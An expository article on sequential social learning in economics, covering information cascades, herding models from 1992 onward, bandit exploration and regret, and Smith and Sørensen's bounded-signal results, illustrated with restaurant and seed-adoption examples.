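# Social learning in sequential decisions: herding, exploration and efficiency

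## The problem: people who decide in turn and learn from those before them

Social learning means revising one's beliefs by watching what others do, seeing how it turns out for them, or talking to them. Economists have mostly studied the case where people face the same decision one after another and each can observe those who went before. This is how diners choose restaurants and doctors choose treatments. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. The earlier patients may have had a good reason, or they may have been copying too. Most of the theory concerns when people who learn this way end up making the right choice, how long that takes, and whether anyone could help them do better.

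### A line of diners

In a simple example, a street has two new restaurants, the Harbour and the Lantern. One is better, but nobody knows which yet. Diners arrive one at a time, and each chooses a restaurant.

The *state* θ is the unknown fact that determines which choice is best, with θ = H if the Harbour is better and θ = L if the Lantern is. The *prior* is the probability that people give to each state before they have any evidence, here one half. Each diner also has a *private signal*, such as a tip from a friend that nobody else hears. The tip favours either the Harbour (h) or the Lantern (ℓ), and it is right with probability p. Given the state, diners' tips are independent of one another. The *action* is the restaurant that diner n chooses, and the *observed history* is whatever diner n can see of the n − 1 earlier diners. A diner gets a payoff of 1 at the better restaurant and 0 at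 the other, so the choice with the highest expected payoff is the one most likely to be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues take this as their base case. They also assume that everyone knows how the model works, including p, and knows that everyone else knows it. That is a strong assumption, and some later models drop it.

Diners combine evidence by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in odds. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of L, so a probability of one half means odds of 1, and three quarters means odds of 3. The rule is

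posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in state H than in state L. Let the tips be right 70 per cent of the time. A friend recommends the Harbour with probability 0.7 if it is better and 0.3 if it is not, so an h tip has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. Starting from odds of 1, the diner moves to 7/3, a probability of 70 per cent. Two h tips give 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 84 per cent. An h tip and an ℓ tip give 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, and the diner is back where she started. Only the lead of one kind of tip over the other matters.

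The prior can outweigh the tip. If a trusted guidebook put the Harbour at 80 per cent (odds of 4), an ℓ tip would lower the odds to 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or 63 per cent, and the diner would be right, given what she knows, to go to the Harbour against her friend's advice.

Together, a group of such diners has strong evidence about which restaurant is better. Among a hundred tips, about seventy will typically favour the better restaurant and thirty the other. A lead of forty gives odds of (7/3)⁴⁰, more than 500 trillion to one, that the favoured restaurant is better. The difficulty is getting that knowledge to the diners who need it.

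### What the next person can see

How much people learn from those before them depends on what they can observe. If diners learn their predecessors' *signals*, because everyone repeats the friend's tip aloud, the evidence accumulates and late diners are almost certain to choose well.

More often people see only *actions*, as when a diner sees that one restaurant is full and the other is empty. The first diner's choice reveals her tip, since she had nothing else to go on. Later choices are harder to interpret, because each depends on both the diner's own tip and what that diner saw. A choice also doesn't show how confident the diner was. Someone who thinks the Harbour is 51 per cent likely to be better makes the same choice as someone who is 99 per cent sure. An outsider who knows the model can still work out a probability of the state from the choices alone, and this probability is the *public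 belief*. When people see only actions, the public belief may stop improving long before it gets near certainty, which is how rational people in the herding models of 1992 can all make the same mistake.

The third possibility is that people see *outcomes*, as they do when diners post honest reviews. Outcomes are evidence about the restaurant, so nobody has to guess why earlier diners chose it. But a meal at the Harbour gives no information about how dinner at the Lantern would have been, so the reviews cover only the restaurants people have already chosen.

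### Using information and leaving it behind

Every person in the line therefore uses information from earlier people and produces information for later ones. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes users of a recommendation site in this way. They have a reason to care about the information they use, but usually none to care about the information they produce.

Suppose diners choose in turn between two restaurants, and each can read the reviews of those who went before. Everyone knows that a meal at the Harbour is worth 6 points. A meal at the Lantern is worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and one visit would reveal which. The first diner expects 5 points from the Lantern, so she goes to the Harbour. Her review is accurate but adds nothing to what the second diner already knew, so he also goes to the Harbour, as does everyone after him. A hundred diners collect 600 points.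 If the first had tried the Lantern, she would have lost 1 point on average, but each of the other ninety-nine would have expected 8 points instead of 6, because they would go to the Lantern if it was worth 10 and to the Harbour if not. The expected total would have been 797 points. Even with only two diners, it would have been 13 points instead of 12.

Economists call this an *information externality* because the chooser ignores how the choice affects what later people know. Everyone in the example uses the available evidence correctly, and nobody is malicious. One person bears the burden of the experiment, while many others benefit. Slivkins adds that even people who look ahead would rather let someone else run the experiment and learn from the result.

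The same externality arises when people see only others' actions. If a diner's tip favours the Lantern but she follows the crowd into the Harbour, her choice doesn't reveal her tip to later diners. Choosing the Lantern would have given them new information, at a slightly higher risk of a poor meal for her.

### The bandit problem

If people have no private signals and one decision-maker chooses for the whole line, the problem becomes the *multi-armed bandit*, which statisticians had studied since the 1930s. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different and unknown average payouts. In each round he pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2008) describes this as a model of the trade-off between exploration (trying the arms to find the best one) and exploitation (playing the arm that currently looks best). The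 first practical motive was medical, as researchers wanted to learn from trials while giving as few patients as possible the inferior treatment.

The usual measure of performance is *regret*, which Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952, according to the short history in *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017). If two arms have average rewards μ₁ and μ₂, regret over T rounds is

R(T) = T × max(μ₁, μ₂) − expected total reward,

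the amount lost by not knowing the better arm from the start. A sensible rule tries both arms until the results separate them with high confidence and then stays with the winner. Slivkins shows that its regret grows roughly like the square root of T in the worst case, and only like the logarithm of T when the gap between the arms is fixed. Under either rate the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

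A line of *myopic* agents, who maximise only the reward from the present choice, does much worse. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) recall a classic example in which each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 and the line starts with one trial of each. Suppose the good arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the bad one with probability 0.5. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the good arm's trial fails and the bad arm's succeeds. Everyone then plays the bad arm, because its one success keeps its average above zero while the good arm's average stays at zero. The line loses an average of 0.2 per round from then on, so the expected regret over T rounds is at least 0.03 × T.

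Such failures may be partly due to thin starting data, but *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that they occur for a wide range of myopic behaviour, including mild optimism or pessimism about uncertain arms. The 2026 paper then studied people who each make several choices in a row, and so have a private reason to explore. For any fixed number of choices per person, there is still a positive probability that people give up on the better arm after a few trials, and regret still grows in proportion to time. The proof covers two arms with random 0-or-1 rewards, a small cost for each pull, and a history that everyone can see in full. Where rewards never vary and a person cares only about the better of two tries, the first person tries both arms, which solves the problem.

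### A lone learner can also stop too soon

If one person stays forever and makes every decision, that person keeps every benefit of experimenting. This removes the externality, but the learner can still end up with the worse option. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with a shopkeeper who can charge one of two prices, does not know how often customers will buy at either, and plans ahead optimally. As Smith and Sørensen (2005) summarise the result in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, the shopkeeper eventually settles on one price, and with positive probability it is the less profitable one.

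Bad luck causes this when combined with *discounting*, which means giving later payoffs less weight. In a simplified version of the street example, a diner eats out every week. He knows that the Harbour serves a good meal half the time. At first, he thinks the Lantern is equally likely to serve one 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time. Each dinner at the Lantern is then as informative as a tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, so the earlier arithmetic still applies. Next week's meal counts δ times as much as this week's, the one after that δ² times as much, and so on.

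His best plan is to keep going to the Lantern until bad meals outnumber good ones by some lead k, and then to switch permanently to the Harbour. The value of k depends on what one unit is worth today if he receives it only when the lead of bad meals next grows by one. With δ = 0.9, it is worth 0.345 if the Lantern is the better place and 0.805 if it is the worse, because the lead grows sooner in that case. He should stay as long as the odds in the Lantern's favour exceed (1 − 0.805)/(1 − 0.345), or about 0.30. The odds are 0.43 after a lead of one bad meal and 0.18 after a lead of two, so k = 2. If the Lantern is the better place, the chance that bad meals ever reach a lead of k is (3/7)ᵏ.

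| Discount factor δ | Lead of bad meals at which he quits | Chance that he abandons a better Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only tonight counts) | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

(The first row has him try the Lantern when he is indifferent.) Patience makes the error rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Once he leaves the Lantern, he collects no more evidence about it, so nothing can correct his error.

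The best plan looks much harder to find when there are several unknown arms, but John Gittins showed in the 1970s that a learner who discounts future rewards at a constant rate does best by giving each arm a number, now called the *Gittins index*, and always playing the arm with the highest one. The index is, in effect, the guaranteed reward per round that the learner would value as much as the arm, including the chance to learn about the arm and drop it. A learner who follows this rule can still end up on the wrong arm, as Rothschild's shopkeeper does. That result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by F. P. Kelly that the undiscounted version of the index rule leads to complete learning.

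A person can repeat some choices many times without learning anything from them. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who knows that the fraction of customers who buy at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. At a price of 1, both formulas predict that half of customers will buy, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which formula is right. A seller who always sets the price that looks best for the next customer can drift to such a price and stay there.

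Smith and Sørensen proved that herding belongs to the same family of problems. One experimenter who never hears the tips can take the place of the diners. Each evening he gives a machine a rule, such as "go to the Lantern only if the tip favours it". The machine receives the tip and applies the rule, and the experimenter sees only which restaurant it picks. If he cares only about the current evening, he chooses exactly the rules that selfish diners would follow, and his failure to learn corresponds to their mistaken herd.

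### What counts as doing well

A line can look good by one standard and poor by another, and the literature uses four.

Eventual correctness, or *asymptotic learning*, requires the probability of a right choice to approach one as more people decide, however long that takes. If the nth diner errs with probability 1/n, this condition holds, but the expected number of mistakes is about 14 over the first million diners and grows without bound. If the error probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number of mistakes never reaches 2.

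The total number of mistakes is therefore a stricter test, and learning is *efficient* in this sense if the expected total over an endless line is finite. Diners who could all hear one another's 70 per cent tips would pass, making about 2.6 wrong choices on average however long the line. Whether diners who see only actions can pass depends on how strong private signals can be.

Discounted welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, with less weight on later people. It is the natural goal for a *planner*, a real or imagined designer who cares about the whole line. Like Rothschild's shopkeeper, a planner who discounts will accept some risk of lasting error, in this case to spare early diners too many bad meals. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) found in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* that such a planner would still let herds form, though less readily than selfish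 people do.

Finally, regret accounts for the size of each mistake. If every wrong choice loses one point, as on the street with the two restaurants, regret equals the expected number of mistakes. Otherwise the two can differ widely. For example, a thousand dinners at a place that is worse by a hundredth of a point add as much regret as twenty at a place that is worse by half a point.

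## 1992: how rational people can all settle on the wrong choice

### Conformity before the herding models

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists four explanations that economists and sociologists already had for why people in one place tend to behave alike. A group may punish people who deviate. People may gain directly from choosing what others choose, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. They may like to conform. Or early choosers may tell later ones what they have learned.

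Punishment, gains from doing what others do and a taste for conformity can all keep a society at a poor choice, and leaving that choice gets harder as more people join. Honest communication that costs nothing should lead everyone to the right choice, so it can't explain why large numbers of people get things wrong. None of these four accounts explains why behaviour that looks settled so often changes fast. As examples of such changes, the three economists, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave unmarried couples living together, which was a scandal in the 1950s and hardly noticed by the 1980s, and the rejection of communism, which began in Poland and soon spread through Eastern Europe. They granted that some models of punishment can produce sudden shifts, but only for particular values of the parameters.

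Their own explanation requires only that people learn sensibly from each other's choices, not that they face punishment or wish to conform. Abhijit Banerjee, then at Princeton, had the same idea independently and published it two months earlier.

### Two restaurants and a hundred diners

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) opens with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is the better of the two. A hundred people arrive one by one. Each has a private signal in favour of one restaurant, all the signals are equally reliable, and each person sees where the earlier ones went. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first.

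Banerjee doesn't say how reliable the signals are, so suppose that they are right 70 per cent of the time. The first diner, whose signal favours A, multiplies prior odds of 51/49 by 7/3, gets about 2.4 in favour of A, and goes to A. The second diner can infer the first one's signal from that choice. Her own signal favours B and is just as reliable, so the two cancel, her odds return to 51/49, and she goes to A. She would have gone there too if her signal had favoured A, so her choice reveals nothing about it. The third diner therefore learns only the first diner's signal, also has a signal for B, and also goes to A. So does everyone else, although the hundred signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

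Banerjee then imagines that the second diner always follows her own signal, so she goes to B. The third diner sees one person at each restaurant, has his own signal for B, and goes to B, as does everyone after him. When the second diner instead joins the first at A, she harms the ninety-eight people after her. Banerjee calls this the *herd externality*, a case of the information externality.

The result depends only on the first diner's signal, so it does not require a 99 to 1 split. When B is the better restaurant, her signal is misleading 30 per cent of the time, and the whole line then follows her to A.

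### Adopt or reject

The basic model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch can be described with farmers who decide in turn whether to plant a new seed. Planting costs ½, and the seed is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so neither choice is better on average at the start. Each farmer has a private signal, h (good) or ℓ (bad), which is right with probability p > ½. Each farmer also sees what all the earlier farmers chose, but not how their harvests turned out. A farmer should plant the seed if it is more likely than not to be good, and tosses a coin if the chances are exactly even.

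Farmer 1 has only a signal and follows it, so the choice reveals the signal.

Suppose farmer 1 adopts. If farmer 2 has an h signal, she adopts too. If she has an ℓ signal, it cancels the h she infers from farmer 1's choice, and she tosses a coin.

Farmer 3 may find that both adopted. Farmer 1 certainly had an h signal. Farmer 2 either had one too or had an ℓ signal and a coin that came up for adoption. Two adoptions therefore occur with probability

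p² + p(1 − p)/2 = p(p + 1)/2 if the seed is good, and

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 if it is bad.

With p = 0.7 these are 0.595 and 0.195, so the odds that the seed is good are about 3.05, a probability of 75 per cent. If farmer 3 has an ℓ signal, the odds fall to 3.05 × 3/7 = 1.31, which still favours the seed. For any p, an ℓ signal leaves odds of (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is more than 1 whenever p is more than ½. Farmer 3 therefore adopts whatever the signal, which starts an informational cascade. By the same reasoning, two rejections start a cascade of rejection.

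If one of the first two farmers adopted and the other rejected, their signals must have been opposite. Farmer 3 is then in the same position as farmer 1, and farmer 4 in the same position as farmer 2. So a farmer needs to know only the number of adoptions so far minus the number of rejections. A cascade starts when this count reaches +2 or −2. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) uses the same count for people who learn to rank many items from one another. Each pair of items has its own count, and the pair's order is permanently fixed once its count reaches +2 or −2.

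Once a cascade starts, it lasts. If farmer n would make the same choice with either signal, that choice is equally likely whether the seed is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Everyone can work this out, so the public belief doesn't move. Farmer n + 1 then starts from the same public belief, has a signal of the same strength and faces the same payoffs, so she also makes that choice with either signal. The same reasoning applies to every later farmer, whether or not the choice is right.

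The paper also proves that a cascade is practically certain to start if the line is long enough. This holds for any finite number of signals and possible values of the seed, as long as higher signals are better news and no possible value exactly equals the seed's cost. If no cascade ever started, choices would keep revealing information, and the public belief would get arbitrarily close to certainty. But then one more signal of limited strength couldn't change anyone's choice, so a cascade would have started after all. In practice, a cascade usually starts long before anyone is close to certain.

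### How often the crowd is right

Suppose the seed is good. After two farmers, a correct cascade has started with probability p(p + 1)/2, and no cascade has started with probability p(1 − p) = p − p². In the second case the next two farmers begin afresh. The chance that there is still no cascade after an even number n of farmers is therefore

(p − p²)^(n/2),

and adding up the chances that a correct cascade starts with the first pair, the second pair and so on gives

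P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

With p = 0.7, the chance that no cascade has started is 21 per cent after two farmers and 0.04 per cent after ten. The farmers settle on the right choice about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a farmer who had never seen a neighbour's field.

The coin toss accounts for part of this poor result. In a later survey with Omer Tamuz, the three economists assume instead that an undecided person follows her own signal. The first two choices then always reveal both signals. A pair starts a correct cascade with probability p² and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)², so the line ends up right with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or about 84 per cent when p is 0.7. An overconfident farmer 2 would have the same effect, because she would follow her own signal instead of tossing a coin. The survey gives this as an example of a small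 bias in one person that helps everybody behind her.

| Accuracy of one signal | Long line, undecided people toss a coin | Long line, undecided people follow their signal | Majority of 100 pooled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 99.998% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | over 99.999% |

The last column shows how well the group could have done if everyone had announced their signals. A hundred pooled signals of 70 per cent accuracy favour the wrong choice about 1.6 times in 100,000. A line of a hundred farmers, or a million, settles on the wrong choice about one time in four under the coin-toss rule and nearly one time in six under the other rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that, under the coin-toss rule, seeing others' choices always brings less than half the improvement that pooling would. When signals are 70 per cent accurate,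 it brings less than a fifth.

Nobody in the line would be better off ignoring the others, since 75 is more than 70. But very few people contribute to the result. According to the survey, an average of fewer than four people act on their own signal before a cascade begins, even with the more favourable rule and very weak signals. The order of those few signals can decide the result. Everyone adopts if the first four are h, h, ℓ, ℓ, but everyone rejects if they are ℓ, ℓ, h, h.

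### Many options, and a case for hiding early choices

In Banerjee's full model, people look for the one good investment among many, rather than choosing between two restaurants. Each investment is represented by a number between 0 and 1, and all but one pay nothing, however close they are to the right one. Each person gets a signal with probability α, and the signal is correct with probability β. An incorrect signal is a number drawn at random. People choose in turn and see the earlier choices, but not who had a signal. Nobody finds out which option pays until everyone has chosen.

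Banerjee breaks ties in the way that produces the least herding. Someone with no signal and nobody to copy picks 0. Someone indifferent between her own signal and another person's choice follows her signal. Someone indifferent between several earlier choices takes the one with the highest number.

Suppose that the first person picks 0.32, so she must have had a signal. If the second person has no signal, he copies her. If he has a different signal, it is exactly as likely to be right as hers, so he follows his own. Suppose he also picks 0.32, and the third person has a signal for 0.81. The third person knows that the second either had no signal and copied, or had the same signal as the first. Two wrong signals never fall on the same number, so the second possibility arises only if 0.32 is right. The odds of 0.32 against 0.81 are therefore (1 − α + αβ)/(1 − α), which is more than 1, so the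 third person ignores her own signal and picks 0.32. Everyone after her also picks 0.32, except a person whose signal matches one of the other options already chosen, because such a match proves that the option is right.

So a wrong herd is permanent if nobody has picked the right option by the time someone without a signal starts copying. The first signal is wrong with probability 1 − β. After that, each person either has no signal (probability 1 − α), which starts the herd, or has another wrong signal (probability α(1 − β)), which leaves the matter open, or has the right one. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option is

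(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)),

however large the population. If half the people have signals and half of the signals are right, that is one third. If only a tenth of the signals are right, it is 82 per cent. Had everyone chosen without looking at anyone else, somebody in a large population would almost certainly have found it.

Seeing others' choices can still help. When α = β = ½, the chance of failure is one third, but people who chose alone would be right only a quarter of the time. Banerjee proposes stopping the first n people from seeing anyone's choice and letting everyone after them see all earlier choices. Among the first n, those without signals pick at random, so two people can pick the same number only if both are right, and everyone who comes later then knows the answer. With n = 20, at least two of the twenty have the right signal about 97.6 per cent of the time. In a population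 of 1,000, hiding the first twenty choices gives at least 960 right choices on average, against at most 667 without it.

The scheme benefits large groups. With just two people, Banerjee notes, the ordinary outcome is already as good as any such scheme could make it. He measures the benefit by expected payoff before anyone knows their place in the line, and those who turn out to be among the first twenty are worse off. He also considers a heavy penalty for anyone who copies a choice that proves wrong. People would then copy only when they were certain, though he finds it hard to imagine such a penalty for restaurants.

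Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also suggested hiding early choices, and this works with their signals too. Suppose a hundred people have signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, and follow their own signal when undecided. If they all see the earlier choices, about 84 are right on average. If the first eleven choose blind and their choices then become public, everyone after them is right at least 92 per cent of the time, and about 90 of the hundred are right on average. Some later writers call these first people "guinea pigs". *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) points out that results on bandits imply that the best number of guinea pigs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the group.

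Peres and colleagues study a looser arrangement, in which a few people scattered along the line ignore everybody else and follow their own signal. Nobody knows who these people are. They depart from the crowd more often in a wrong herd than in a right one, so later people can eventually tell which kind of herd they are in by counting the exceptions. There must not be too many of them, because each one makes a mistake whenever their signal is wrong. But if their share falls too quickly, a wrong herd can survive. Peres and colleagues proved that the best share at position t is proportional to 1/t, and the chance of a mistake then also falls like 1/t. With 70 per cent signals, about 2.4 per cent of people near the thousandth position should follow their own signal, and about 0.7 per cent of choices there are wrong. The group therefore achieves asymptotic learning but not efficient learning.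 It also needs some people to ignore good evidence, and in the model they have no reason of their own to do so.

### Why a long cascade breaks easily

Each new member strengthens a bandwagon that depends on punishment or on gains from matching, but not a cascade. If two farmers adopt the seed and a thousand follow them, the odds that the seed is good are still 3.05, because the thousand's choices add no information about it.

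Suppose the government now publishes an unfavourable field trial that is as reliable as one farmer's signal. The odds fall to 1.31. The next farmer adopts if she has an h signal, but with an ℓ signal her odds are 1.31 × 3/7 = 0.56 and she rejects. Her choice depends on her signal again, so later farmers can learn from it. A less reliable trial can have the same effect. With p = 0.7 and the coin-toss rule, an unfavourable report needs to be right only 57 per cent of the time. The report doesn't reverse the cascade by itself, but the next few private signals then determine whether farmers settle on adopting or rejecting.

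Occasional public news makes the group much more likely to choose correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated that, when signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 without public news. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. If public news keeps arriving indefinitely, the group is certain to settle on the right choice eventually.

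One well-informed person late in the line can also break the cascade. If farmer 1,001 is an agronomist whose signal is right 80 per cent of the time, an ℓ signal lowers her odds in favour of the seed to 3.05 × ¼ = 0.76, and she rejects it despite the thousand neighbours who adopted it. If the farmers behind her know how good her information is, they go back to using their own signals.

The same expert does harm when he chooses first. If farmer 1 is right 71 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent, farmer 2 always copies him, the cascade starts at once, and the whole line is right 71 per cent of the time. If farmer 1 is right only 69 per cent of the time, farmer 2 follows her own signal, later farmers have more information, and the line ends up right about 80 per cent of the time. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient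 Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that United States Navy courts still do something similar. This order lets the other judges show what they think before the most respected judge can sway them.

Early public news can hurt for the same reason. In an example with three possible signals, a public announcement that is right 51 per cent of the time lowers the second person's expected gain from 0.0425 to 0.0311. Without the announcement, the first person rejects only if she has the worst signal. If the announcement is bad news, she also rejects on a middling signal, so her choice reveals less to the second person. He loses more from this than he gains from the news itself. Once a cascade has begun, choices reveal nothing anyway, so public information no longer has this drawback and everyone welcomes it. At least in this model, a health authority with weak evidence might therefore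 do better to wait, though strong evidence, such as that on smoking, would still help everybody.

Even the suspicion that things have changed can end a cascade, which is how Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explain fads. They suppose that after the hundredth person there is a 10 per cent chance that the value is drawn again, so that it changes 5 per cent of the time. If signals are right 90 per cent of the time, person 101 follows their own signal even when it contradicts the cascade, and two contrary signals in a row reverse the cascade. The crowd switches at least 9.35 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as the value changes.

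They illustrated the idea with real cases. For decades doctors removed children's tonsils more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice, and rates differed enormously from place to place. In the late 1960s and the 1970s the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Cascades would produce this sort of local and arbitrary agreement, but other differences between medical systems could too. The case of a village in New Mexico fits less well. The share of growers there planting a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later because people didn't like the taste. They learned this by eating the corn, whereas nobody in the model learns from results.

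### What the result depends on

The farmers have only two choices, so they can't show how confident they are. Suppose each person instead names any number from 0 to 1 as an estimate of the chance that the seed is good, and loses the square of the distance from the truth (1 if it is good, 0 if not). The best answer is what the person believes, so every answer reveals a signal and the group learns the truth. Banerjee made the same point about people who guess an unknown average. He thought herding needs choices too coarse to reveal all of a person's information, and noted that real choices often are, since machines, for instance, come in only a few sizes. His own model has a continuum of options, but a near miss earns no reward, so nobody adjusts a choice slightly in the direction of a signal.

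Adding an option can raise the average loss. Suppose people choose among 0, ½ and 1, with the same loss and signals that are right 70 per cent of the time. After seeing her signal, the first person believes either 0.7 or 0.3, and both are closer to ½ than to 0 or 1. She chooses ½ whatever her signal, so the next person learns nothing from her choice and does the same, and the average loss stays at 0.25 for ever. If people can choose only 0 or 1, and follow their own signals when undecided, the average loss falls to about 0.16.

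A mistaken herd can last only if signals are also limited in strength. If people occasionally received signals strong enough to outweigh any given amount of evidence, one of them would eventually break the herd. Theorists soon worked out the implications.

Herding requires that payoffs not depend much on what others choose. Banerjee looked at a prize for originality, where the first person to pick the right option gets more than those who follow. With a modest extra prize, people still abandon their signals once two others agree. With a large one, they rely on their signals until more people have chosen the same option, but they still follow a big enough crowd as long as followers get something.

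The 1992 models also assume that each person must choose when her turn comes, without waiting to see what others do, and that the price of each choice stays fixed. A restaurant may well charge the same on a full night as on an empty one. But Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch warned that their model did not directly cover stock market bubbles, because shares become more expensive to buy as a bubble grows.

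## From 1993: when a mistaken herd is sure to be corrected

In the 1992 models, a line of people can keep making the wrong choice because they have only a few actions to choose from and no single signal is very strong. Removing either limit ensures that the mistake is eventually corrected, as long as everybody wants the same thing and only two states are possible.

### When choices can vary as finely as beliefs

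When farmers can name any number from 0 to 1 as their estimate of the chance that the seed is good, and lose the square of the error, each answer reveals a signal and no cascade forms. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, established exactly when a line of this kind is certain to reach the right action. (Lee used "informational cascade" for any sequence of actions that settles down, so the term there includes successes.)

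Herding can occur even when people choose from a continuum of actions. Huck and Oechssler (1997) gave an example in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, and Ali (2018) built another in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds* with a small change to Lee's problem. Suppose the form on which farmers write their estimates accepts nothing below 0.2, which still leaves a continuum of answers. Once bad signals outnumber good ones by three, the public belief that the seed is good is 7 per cent. A farmer with a good signal then believes 16 per cent and one with a bad signal believes 3 per cent, so both write 0.2, and later farmers learn nothing from their answers. If the seed is good, the probability that bad signals ever lead by three is (3/7)³, so about 8 per cent of the time a good seed gets the lowest possible grade for ever.

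Ali's explanation is *responsiveness*, meaning that the best action changes with every change in belief. If it does, the group learns the truth however weak the signals are. If the best action for someone who is certain is also best for someone who is nearly certain, the group is guaranteed to learn the truth only when signals can be arbitrarily strong. This second case includes any choice among a finite number of useful options, such as the choice between two restaurants.

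### A common scale for signals

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, put all possible signals on one scale. A diner's *private belief* p is the probability she would give to state H, in which the Harbour is better, if she started from even odds and learned only her own signal. A tip that is right 70 per cent of the time gives a p of 0.7 if it favours the Harbour and 0.3 otherwise. A glance through the window or a long talk with the chef also gives a p between 0 and 1. Her best choice depends only on p and the public belief.

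Signals are bounded if private beliefs stay between two limits strictly inside 0 and 1. They are unbounded if private beliefs can come as close as you like to both 0 and 1, however rarely. *Observational Learning*, a later encyclopedia entry by the same two economists, gives an example of each. In the unbounded example, the density of private beliefs is 2p if the Harbour is better and 2(1 − p) if the Lantern is. About two diners in a hundred then have a private belief below 1 per cent if the Lantern is better, but only one in ten thousand do if the Harbour is. In the bounded example, the densities are 6p and 6(1 − p), and all private beliefs lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so no signal favours either restaurant by odds of more than two to one.

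### Why the public belief has to settle

Suppose that the Harbour really is better, and let x be the public odds that the Lantern is. The diners are learning if x shrinks towards 0. When a diner takes action a, Bayes' rule gives

new x = x × P(a | L) / P(a | H).

Since the true state is H, she takes action a with probability P(a | H). The average of the new x over her possible actions is therefore

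Σ P(a | H) × x × P(a | L) / P(a | H) = x × Σ P(a | L) = x.

A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. This one can't fall below 0, so it can't swing up and down for ever. If x were a share price, someone who bought whenever it fell below 1 and sold whenever it rose above 2 would gain at least 1 each time and could lose at most 1 on the last purchase. Endless swings would bring unlimited gains, which is impossible in a fair game, so x settles at a limit. The diners also can't become certain of the wrong answer, because that would require x to grow without limit, and if x starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000.

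The public odds x can converge only to a value at which the diners' choices no longer change them. With two states and shared tastes, any choice that depends on the private signal is informative, because signals for the Lantern are more common when the Lantern is better. The limit must therefore lie in the *cascade set*, the range of public odds at which everyone makes the same choice whatever their signal. In the bounded example, everyone goes to the Harbour if x is at most ½ and to the Lantern if x is at least 2. With unbounded signals, some signal can outweigh any finite, nonzero odds, so the only remaining possible limit is 0.

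This is the core of Smith and Sørensen's main theorem, which covers two states, finitely many actions and people with the same tastes. If signals are unbounded, the line is certain to settle on the right choice. If signals are bounded, it settles on a wrong one with positive probability, unless the prior makes everyone choose correctly from the start. Ali adds the case in between, where signals can be arbitrarily strong in favour of the Lantern but not of the Harbour. A mistaken herd at the Harbour then always breaks, while a mistaken herd at the Lantern may last.

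The martingale also gives the chance of a mistake. In the bounded example x starts at 1, always stays between ½ and 2, and ends at one of those two values. Its average remains 1, so if π is the probability that it ends at ½,

½π + 2(1 − π) = 1, which gives π = 2/3.

The line settles on the better restaurant two thirds of the time, while the first diner, who has nobody to watch, is right 58 per cent of the time. The strongest signal anyone could receive is also right exactly two thirds of the time, so an endless line does no better than a single diner with that signal. The same holds in any symmetric example in which the public belief x approaches the edge of the cascade set without jumping past it. When tips are right 70 per cent of the time, x jumps past the edge, which is how the farmers reached 75 per cent.

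With unbounded signals, the average of x also stays at 1, although x itself almost certainly goes to 0. The average stays at 1 because a few lines begin with a long run of mistakes and have a very large x for a while.

### One choice against the crowd

A diner who goes to the Lantern must have judged it the better choice, given the whole history and her own signal. The next diner sees the same history and knows that her predecessor's signal justified going to the Lantern. So even before she uses her own signal, she must think the Lantern is at least as good a choice. One contrary choice therefore outweighs a herd of any length. Smith and Sørensen call this the *overturning principle*.

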